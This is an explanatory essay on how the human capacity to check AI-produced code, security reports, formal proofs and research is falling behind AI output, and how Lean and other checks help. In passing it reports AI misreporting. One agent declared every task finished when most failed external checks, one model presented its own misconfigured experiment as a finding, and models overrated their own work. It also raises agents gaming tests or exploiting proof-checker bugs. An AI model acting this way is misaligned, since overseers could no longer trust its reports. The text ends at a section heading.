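The IRS and Social Security turned to software after losing staff. In programming, the shortage can come later, when a company has adopted agents to get more out of its engineers and then has too few people to check the result. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) says that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic has an interest in these figures because it sells Claude, and the volume of code is a poor measure of its value. But engineers can't read 45 times faster than they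 did in 2024, so they must be reading less of each change or leaving part of the checking to software.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

A programmer who wants to alter a shared program submits the change as a *pull request*. A colleague normally reads it, comments or asks for corrections, and approves it before anyone *merges* it into the program. Software firms relied on this form of prior review long before they had agents.

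*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The researchers attributed at least a 1.5-fold rise to AI, but could not determine how much of the remaining increase it caused.

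More developers were also submitting code, so the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives rough figures for every 100 changes the company used to make.

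| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer roughly doubled the number of changes approved without comment, while still commenting on about three a month. Reviewers were probably reading faster, since they had twice as many changes to read and commented on no more of them, though a silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. To compensate, the company expanded its use of AI reviewers from about 19% of changes to about 84%, and late in the period it began to let software approve some changes by itself.

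AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They attracted about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of correction, so He and colleagues suspect that the delay came more from a bottleneck among reviewers than from extra repair work. The company had many new projects and a generous budget for AI, both of which favoured higher output. Its review delays may be more typical, since few firms have reviewers to spare.

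### Did more faults reach users?

So far, the evidence does not show a collapse in quality. At the company, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But developers reverse a change only if someone notices the fault, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He et al. accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, so their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one.

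Agents also do fairly well in studies of public code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes were slightly less likely than people's to introduce bugs. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which covers five coding agents, found no type of security weakness that was more common in agents' code than in people's. Agents left passwords and keys in their code less often than people did.

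These results partly reflect human review, which may have caught many of the agents' mistakes before anyone could count them, just as physicians could catch mistakes in the first phase of Utah's Doctronic pilot. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that on public projects, people merge agents' changes without review more often than changes written by humans, but the gap is narrowing, and in a typical project almost every change gets some review. The depth of review also varies. *Not All Agents Are Equal* reports an average of 3.6 human reviews for each change by GitHub's Copilot, the most of any agent. However, its review records covered only about half of Copilot's changes and as few as 5% of another agent's.

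Users can encounter more faults even if agents' code is no worse than people's. If the same share of changes contains a fault and the company merges three times as many changes, it releases three times as many faults. The number of faults can rise even when a smaller share of changes is reversed, because reversals per developer at the company rose by a factor of 1.4 while changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

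### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around the difference between producing work and checking it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Each task in the model has two costs. The first is what an agent's work costs:

cost to automate = *H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

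*H* measures how complicated the task is, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is the firm's private data. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The second is what it costs a person to check the result:

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the expert's pay, *t* is the time it takes to find out whether the result is right, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, when the computer rejects the code, while an investor in a new company may wait years. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee a failure without waiting for it. But scarce experts charge more. An expert who checks twice as fast at three times the hourly rate makes the check 50% more expensive.

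A firm uses an agent for a task when automating it costs less than a person's wage. It has the work checked when verifying it costs less than *B*, the most the firm will pay for a check. These two conditions divide tasks into four groups, shown here with invented numbers for an economy of 100 tasks.

| | People can afford to check | People cannot afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper for an agent | Safe industrial zone: 30 tasks | Runaway risk zone: 30 tasks |
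| Cheaper for a person | Human artisan zone: 20 tasks | Pure tacit zone: 20 tasks |

Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In the table, the gap is 60% minus 50%, or 10 percentage points. This understates the problem because agents don't do 20 of the 50 checkable tasks, which means they do 30 tasks in 100 with nobody checking them. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gap only as a rough gauge of the risk.

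It predicts that the gap will widen, because computing power keeps growing while people's time does not. The damage depends on how much work agents do, how much of that work goes unchecked, and how often the unchecked work isn't what users wanted. If agents complete 1,000 tasks, people check 600 of them, and a tenth of the other 400 aren't what users wanted, 40 bad results get through. These may be hard to spot, because an agent can meet a measurable target without doing what its users wanted, for example by writing code that passes its tests but exposes customers' data. Having a second AI check the work may not help if both AIs miss the same kinds of error. The company in the review study took that risk when it replaced part of its human review with AI reviewers.

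### When it pays to skip the check

A firm may skip a check it could easily afford. Suppose a task is worth 100, costs 2 to automate and 30 to check, and fails 5% of the time, losing 1,000 each time. Assume the check catches every error and errors cost nothing to correct. Without the check, the expected loss is 50 (5% of 1,000).

| | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm bears the whole loss | 100 − 2 − 50 = 48 | 100 − 2 − 30 = 68 |
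| Firm bears a quarter of the loss | 100 − 2 − 12.5 = 85.5 | 100 − 2 − 30 = 68 |

The firm that bears the whole loss pays for the check. The firm that bears a quarter of it skips the check and gains 17.5, while its customers and others lose 37.5 on average, for a net loss of 20. A firm pays for the check only if it bears more than 60% of the loss, which is one reason liability rules matter. In the model, the most a firm would pay for a check, *B*, is 50 if it bears the whole loss and 12.5 if it bears a quarter, though the task and the danger are the same.

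Real checks miss some errors. If the check catches only 80% of them, a firm that bears the whole loss still nets 58 with the check, compared with 48 without it. If it catches fewer than 60%, the check is no longer worth its cost of 30. A reviewer who approves changes after a glance may well catch fewer than that, although a glance also costs less.

Skipping the human check can also be the right decision. If automatic tests cut the failure rate from 5% to 2%, the expected loss falls to 20. That is less than the 30 a human check costs, so even a firm that bears the whole loss should skip it. An unread change therefore doesn't prove negligence, which depends on how often such changes fail, what a failure costs and who pays. The company in the review study published none of those figures.

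### What the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues take wages, the checking budget and the growth of computing power as given, but a firm harmed by unchecked work may spend more on checking, which would narrow the gap they predict. Their model contains no measured checking costs for any occupation, so it cannot show how wide the gap is today or how fast it is growing. To find out, researchers would need to record, for each task, how long people take to check the work and how many errors they miss.

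Automation is not necessarily getting cheaper. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude's coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. That works out at about $19 per pull request, more than ten times the earlier figure. The cost of a given task may still have fallen, because developers were handing over larger changes and more of the work on each. And $19 is probably less than an engineer earns in an hour, so using the model probably still costs less than careful review.

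A more serious problem is how the paper defines verification. Once a computer can perform a check, such as running a test, the paper counts it as part of doing the task and no longer as verification. Verification then includes only the checks that people must do, so it depends on scarce human time by definition. It would be more useful to know how much checking remains after the tests have run.

Software tests remove a lot of the review work that people would otherwise have to do. A test is a small program that runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. Once someone has written it, running it again takes little effort. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports results from 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted its work as finished in every attempt, but only 44% of that work passed an external check. A firm that relied on the agent's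 own signal that it had finished would have accepted all of the work, including the 56% that failed the check.

Failing a test is stronger evidence that code is faulty than passing is that it works. Jarmak describes someone reviewing a short change that has passed every test, with no record of whether the tests covered the behaviour that mattered. In a large organisation, the full set of tests may be too slow to run for every change. If an agent writes both the code and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Tests are least useful for security, because attackers look for inputs that nobody thought to test. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for properties that someone has stated exactly.

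The paper's remedies mostly aim to lower the cost of checking or raise the amount firms will spend on it. Better monitoring tools could let an expert judge a result sooner. Tamper-proof records could show which model did the work and with what data. Developers could design agents to act cautiously when nobody is supervising them. Liability and insurance would make firms pay for more of the harm, and governments could fund shared checking tools as a public good. A firm could also limit how much it delegates. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks and 40 bad results, a firm that will accept only 20 must either halve the number of tasks or have people check 80% instead of 60%. Delegating less is the simplest remedy, but the firm gives up some of the output it bought the agents to produce.

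### Junior work as training for reviewers

Reviewers learn to recognise bad code partly by writing some. Spinellis made a similar point about organisations that replace staff with agents, and Catalini and colleagues put it into an equation, under the name "missing junior loop". In its simplest form,

d*S*/d*t* = *T* + *P* − *dS*

where *S* is the stock of experience, *T* is what people learn from ordinary work, *P* is now what they learn from deliberate practice, and *d* is the rate at which experience fades or leaves with retiring staff. The stock settles at (*T* + *P*)/*d*.

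Suppose a firm's staff gain 10 units of experience a year from ordinary work, and a tenth of the firm's stock of experience disappears each year. The stock holds steady at 100. Agents then take over 80% of the ordinary work, so staff gain only 2 units a year and the stock falls towards 20. It is about 69 after five years and about 49 after ten, when each check costs twice as much as before, according to the formula for verification. The firm sees the savings in the first month but the higher cost of checking only years later, which makes the decision easy to get wrong. It also has little reason to train people who may leave for a competitor.

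Catalini and colleagues propose simulated practice, in which juniors work through realistic problems, perhaps generated by AI. In the example, practice would have to supply the missing 8 units a year. If an hour of practice taught no more than an hour of work, juniors would spend as long practising as they used to spend working, and the firm would get no output from that time. The proposal therefore depends on practice teaching much more per hour than work does. Catalini and colleagues expect it to, but they say simulation can bring people only to the edge of current knowledge, because agents could take over any task that a simulation captures perfectly.

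Experienced staff also contribute, because their corrections become training data that helps agents take over more of the work. The paper calls this trap the "codifier's curse". It weakens the experts' bargaining power, but it could also relieve the shortage if agents became reliable at those tasks.

The evidence for a missing generation of experts is still indirect. The paper cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. That fits the theory, but it will take years to find out whether having fewer young employees in 2025 leads to fewer competent reviewers in 2035.

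The equation also leaves out what people learn from review, counting only experience from doing work and from practice. That seems wrong for programming, where, as He and colleagues note, review spreads knowledge among colleagues as well as catching faults. A junior who reads an agent's change closely, works out why it fails and explains the fault probably learns much more than one who approves 20 changes without comment. If so, a company that wants to keep its supply of reviewers has another reason to protect time for careful review.

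### From finding flaws to repairing them

Agents can also search existing code for security flaws, which shifts the shortage from reviewing code to repairing it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model for this purpose. *Open-source* software is code that anyone may read, use and change, and much of the internet runs on it. Each open-source program is looked after by *maintainers*, many of them volunteers, who decide which changes to accept, answer reports of faults and release new versions.

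When a model flags a possible flaw, someone has to check whether it is real and how serious it is. Anthropic then reports it privately to the maintainers, who confirm it, write or review a fix and release a new version. Anthropic tracks these reports in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, based on the ledger of 2 November.

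| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Only about 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed. Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, which makes the result look far worse. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers because Anthropic had not yet reported most of them to anyone.

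The figure of 217 is probably too low as well. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the count with Anthropic's dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they answered the report. That is 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects. Maintainers patched about 90 a month over roughly seven months. At that pace, they would need more than four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even with no new reports. The pace may pick up, because many of the reports are recent. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

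Companies that repair their own products have done better. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. SecurityPal (2026), another security company, contrasted this with open-source software, where repairs depend on volunteers. An obvious explanation is that companies have paid engineers who know the code and can reassign them from other work. But these are the companies' own accounts, and no public record lists the flaws that remain unfixed in their products.

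### False alarms and the limits of human checking

People are also scarce at the first step. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, and described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Anthropic responded with a free scanner that sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them. According to Poireault, it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. Maintainers get the information sooner this way, but they also have to check it themselves when they already have a backlog of repairs.

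The amount of review work depends on the share of false alarms. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings are correct. According to Cornelißen, this figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms have examined, about 17% of the total, and it counts as correct both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a very different experience. They received 45 reports and had published 34 by early November. Of those 34, they judged that 19 were not security flaws and six were real flaws of low severity, and they had yet to assess the other nine. At that rate, maintainers have to examine about four reports to find one minor flaw. VulnCheck noted a similar result for an earlier batch in May, when only one of five findings was confirmed as a flaw. Curl is one project, and its false-alarm rate may not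 hold elsewhere. But maintainers more generally also disagree with the model about severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, against 51.3% for the maintainers, and a rating that puts nearly every flaw in the top categories is little help in deciding what to repair first.

Few of these flaws seem to have led to attacks so far. VulnCheck, which sells data about security flaws, traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. That is reassuring about the published flaws, most of which had a fix available or on the way, but it is weak evidence about the thousands that remain private.

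Undisclosed flaws may not stay secret for long. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which Garrity attributes to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Maintainers may therefore have already repaired some of these flaws. But if other defenders can find the same flaws within months, attackers can too.

### Relieving the maintainers

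Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines because of the risk that others will find the same flaws. Someone who finds a flaw customarily keeps it private for a set period, then publishes it whether or not a fix exists. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. The company will agree to longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and the new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

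A shorter deadline makes sense if secrecy no longer protects users for 90 days. It may push a maintainer to put a serious flaw ahead of other work, but it doesn't give maintainers more time. If a project has no one available to fix the flaw, attackers will learn about it from the publication while users still have no fix. Anthropic accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch with its reports where possible, to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project, and to give eligible maintainers six months' free use of Claude.

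A patch helps most when it comes with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The maintainer must still decide whether the patch breaks something else, the same checking problem the software company had with its pull requests. A volunteer has less incentive to check than the example firm that bears a quarter of the loss, because the volunteer gets no revenue from the program and users suffer most of the harm from a bad patch. Many maintainers check carefully anyway, out of pride or concern for their users, but nobody should count on such care for thousands of extra reports.

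Better checking before a report goes out would save maintainers more time. Cornelißen runs a small project that uses AI to search open-source code for flaws. It reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, each with a reproducible demonstration, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Each project received an average of eight reports, slightly more than Anthropic's average of 7.5, so the number of reports alone does not explain why maintainers fixed so many more. The projects may have been more active or the flaws easier to repair. Cornelißen credits the checking, but admits that it limits how many flaws he can report.

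The remaining remedy is to pay people to do the repairs. Most open-source projects have no vacancies that would show up in labour statistics, so this is a shortage only in the planners' sense. It should be easier to relieve than a shortage of doctors, because many experienced programmers already work for companies that depend on the same code, and those companies could pay them to spend some of their time repairing it. Newcomers would need time to learn a program before anyone could rely on their judgement, but they would learn by doing the repairs, and some could later become maintainers.

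## Mathematics and research: when experts cannot read all the work

Money could relieve the shortage of people to repair open-source code, but it helps less when the shortage is of expertise, as in research mathematics. AI agents now write proofs longer than any specialist could read in a career. Mathematicians can still be sure such a proof is correct, because a computer can check every step. Computers can't check most other research this way, so experts still have to.

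### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is software in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. The result is a *formal proof*. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The proof assistant most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

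To state the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone must first define an even number as one that equals twice some whole number. The proof starts with *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m* and shows that *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). Lean checks that each step follows from a basic rule or from a theorem it has already checked. If someone writes 2(*k* + *m* + 1) by mistake, the last equality fails and Lean rejects the proof.

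A small program inside Lean, called the *kernel*, makes this decision. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof must pass the kernel before it counts, so users need to trust only that component. The AI that writes the proof can guess or misunderstand the problem, and its failed attempts do no harm. The arrangement works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Similarly, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 do.

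### Two proofs too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½. The zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports Alpöge as saying that a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge had guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

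The second result concerns *groups*, which are collections of transformations such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into *simple* groups, and the classification of finite simple groups lists all of these as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in Lean in 24 days.

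People could hardly have written this proof by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 years of human work and came to some 500,000 lines. At that rate, the 43.1 million lines of the classification would have taken more than 1,700 years of work. That figure is too high, because AI-written proofs can be longer than necessary (in another project, pruning cut one from about 500,000 lines to 200,000). But even a tenth of that labour would have been impractical, so the alternative to using AI was to have no formal proof for many years.

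### Does the statement mean what people intended?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people must check that it is the statement they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a meaningful statement, though nobody can prove it.

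A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that *n* is a multiple of 4 to Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean would accept a proof that mathematicians have known for centuries, and the file could still have the full theorem's name on it.

For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported the statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody had written it to suit the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows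 that two files contain everything Alpöge claimed to prove. The other 175,185 files only support the proof.

The classification is harder to check. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, so the theorem's statement depends on definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI wrote.

| | Riemann hypothesis | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Length in Lean | 17 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
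| Earlier human proof | None | About 15,000 pages |
| Where the definitions come from | Mathlib, vetted by experts | About 5,600 crucial lines in an AI-written library |

In mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups. The author thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's agents had proved it. The proof is good evidence against one kind of mistake. If a definition described the wrong group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the list would be incomplete, the theorem would be false and no sound proof could exist. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove. Someone who knows both group theory and Lean therefore still needs to read the 5,600 lines, which is a large job but covers only about one line in 7,700.

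Some statements need even more reading. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, even before anyone begins to prove the conjecture.

People also need to check which theorem the code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who assumed that a computer had checked the main theorem of every paper with Lean code would have been wrong about roughly one in eight.

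### Is the checking program sound?

A bug that lets the kernel accept a false proof is serious because anyone who can prove one false statement, such as 0 = 1, can prove anything. For many years people found very few such bugs, but Breitner reports a short spike in discoveries in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some users began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof they asked for. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone told it to.

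The standard precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they do not all have the same bug. Lean users can now choose from 36 checkers. But the logic that the checkers all implement could itself be flawed. Breitner therefore wanted to justify a checker's decisions in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics.

In his first attempt, the program interpreted each Lean expression as a set. Whenever it replaced one expression with another, it had to prove that both stood for the same set, which was too slow for practical use. His later checker, con-leche, does not repeat that work for every proof, because it comes with a general proof that it can never accept a false proof, provided set theory is consistent. A computer had to check that general proof too, so some doubt remains, but much less than with an ordinary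 program.

Breitner had only just created con-leche when Alpöge released the Riemann proof. The same day, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard *axioms*, or basic assumptions. Checking the axioms matters because a cheat could add the hypothesis as an axiom. Con-leche accepted the whole proof, and so did another independent checker, nanoda, in under 28 minutes. By the next day dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct.

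Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped to write the proof. That would be a serious weakness in most audits, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat these checks without Claude Code. An ordinary computer may not be enough. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores.

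### Why nobody has to read the proof

Reading 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. With Lean, people need to check only the statement and a few programs, and they can reuse the programs for the next proof. In terms of Catalini and colleagues' model of the costs of verifying an agent's work, computing time has replaced nearly all the expert time. The agent does not have to be honest or competent, because the kernel rejects a bad proof whatever the reason for it. Utah needed physicians to check Doctronic's renewals because no program can confirm in this way that a patient's dose is still right.

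Formal checking can also be stricter than the expert review it replaces. While rewriting the classification, Axiom's team had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, besides many misprints and small errors. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the theorem in a different way.

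A correct proof may still teach mathematicians very little if nobody understands it. This problem soon eased when a version of the Riemann proof with only 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At ten seconds a line, someone could read it in five or six weeks, though understanding it would take longer.

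*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. Poor definitions could be one cause, because later theorems build on them and experts can read only so many. Hales describes a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code, whose founder talks of a trillion lines. If one line in 7,700 were a definition that someone had to read, as in the classification, experts would have to read about 130 million lines. The real number should be much lower because theorems share definitions, but a shortage of people to check them still seems likely.

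### Research that no program can check

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has tested whether models can do its staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first full round in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of new studies. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt, with no human help.

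Epoch graded the work by hand against a list of requirements it would expect an employee to meet. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of them, and a score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected such work from an employee or sent it back for revision.

Epoch tested six newer models in November, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and struggle to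 pick out the key findings.

An example from the October round shows why such mistakes are hard to catch. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its report might have looked complete to a busy reader. To spot the mistake, a reviewer would have had to ask why so many runs were empty and check the settings, which takes much of the skill needed to design the experiment.

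If work scores 82% on a list of 50 requirements, it meets 41 of them, but the reviewer doesn't know which nine it misses and still has to check all 50. Lean, by contrast, identifies the step that fails.

These results come from a single organisation, whose staff have a personal interest in whether software can replace them. No model passed any task, but that partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will continue to fail the test even as they take over more of the work.

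### What happens when models grade their own work

In the November test, models also rated their own output above better work by people, which makes them risky graders. Suppose a person's report deserves 85 points and a model's deserves 70, but the model adds 20 points to its own work. The model will score its own report at 90 and choose the worse one. It will make the same mistake whenever its report is less than 20 points behind. Asking the same model to grade the pair ten times won't help much, because the error is in the same direction each time.

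The preference could also explain some of the weak research, because a model that overrates its first draft is unlikely to revise it, but Epoch's results do not establish this. A model from another company might grade more fairly, unless it favours the same style of writing. The safest approach is to have experts grade a sample of the same work and measure how far the model's scores differ from theirs. This takes less expert time than grading everything, but an organisation with no qualified experts cannot do it.

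The same concern applies to Anthropic's estimate of how much of its own research AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate refers to work that Claude led under human supervision. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the figure, and a model that overrates its own work might also give itself too much credit for leading a project when a researcher had chosen the question and rejected the bad ideas.

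A steady bias of this kind would have raised the February figure too, so it cannot easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. A growing bias could explain part of the rise, for instance if newer models rated their own contributions more generously. The trend is therefore more convincing than the exact percentage. To check the percentage, Anthropic could ask outside researchers to rate a sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings.

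Epoch has also tested whether AI can automate AI research, and its early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) was "No". A shorter account (Epoch AI, 2026) is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", which is another reason not to rely on a model's description of its own research. Epoch's result is consistent with Anthropic's estimate, since a model can lead a quarter of the work under supervision and still be unable to do the whole job.

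### Will there be enough experts later?

Formal proof reduces the number of experts needed for each result, but experts still have to read the definitions, explain the proofs and judge the research that Lean cannot check. These experts start out as graduate students. Agents may reduce the supply of software reviewers by taking over junior work, and young people may also leave mathematics because they expect AI to take over.

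Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released its hundreds of results, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Opinion may have shifted again since.

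The survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians have become less confident about an academic career, but weaker evidence of how many. If the 268 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 5 or 6 percentage points either way, but people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. The 70% figure also doesn't measure how far their confidence fell. Someone whose estimate went from 60% to 55% counts the same as someone whose estimate went from 60% to 10%.

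Expectations are also a poor guide to how many people will leave. Some respondents would have left anyway, and others will stay because they enjoy the work or find no better job. To measure the loss, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years, record who finished a doctorate and what they did next, and compare them with earlier classes. Applications to doctoral programmes would give an earlier sign.

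Mathematicians who leave universities may still do mathematics. Alpöge works at Anthropic, and Axiom's project included mathematicians as well as engineers. Mathematicians in such jobs could still check what AI produces, but they would often be checking their own employer's work. Outsiders such as Sutherland could verify the Riemann proof within a day because Lean did most of the checking. For research without a formal proof, an independent check depends on having enough experts outside the company that produced it.

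## How delegated work can be supervised and audited

Lean software can check a mathematical proof that no expert has read. Most delegated work has no such checker, so an organisation has to decide how to use the few hours its qualified people have. They can approve every action in advance, approve only certain kinds of action, or check a sample afterwards. The organisation can also have another AI do the checking. These arrangements fail in different ways, and most organisations will need to combine them.

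### One supervisor and 400 actions

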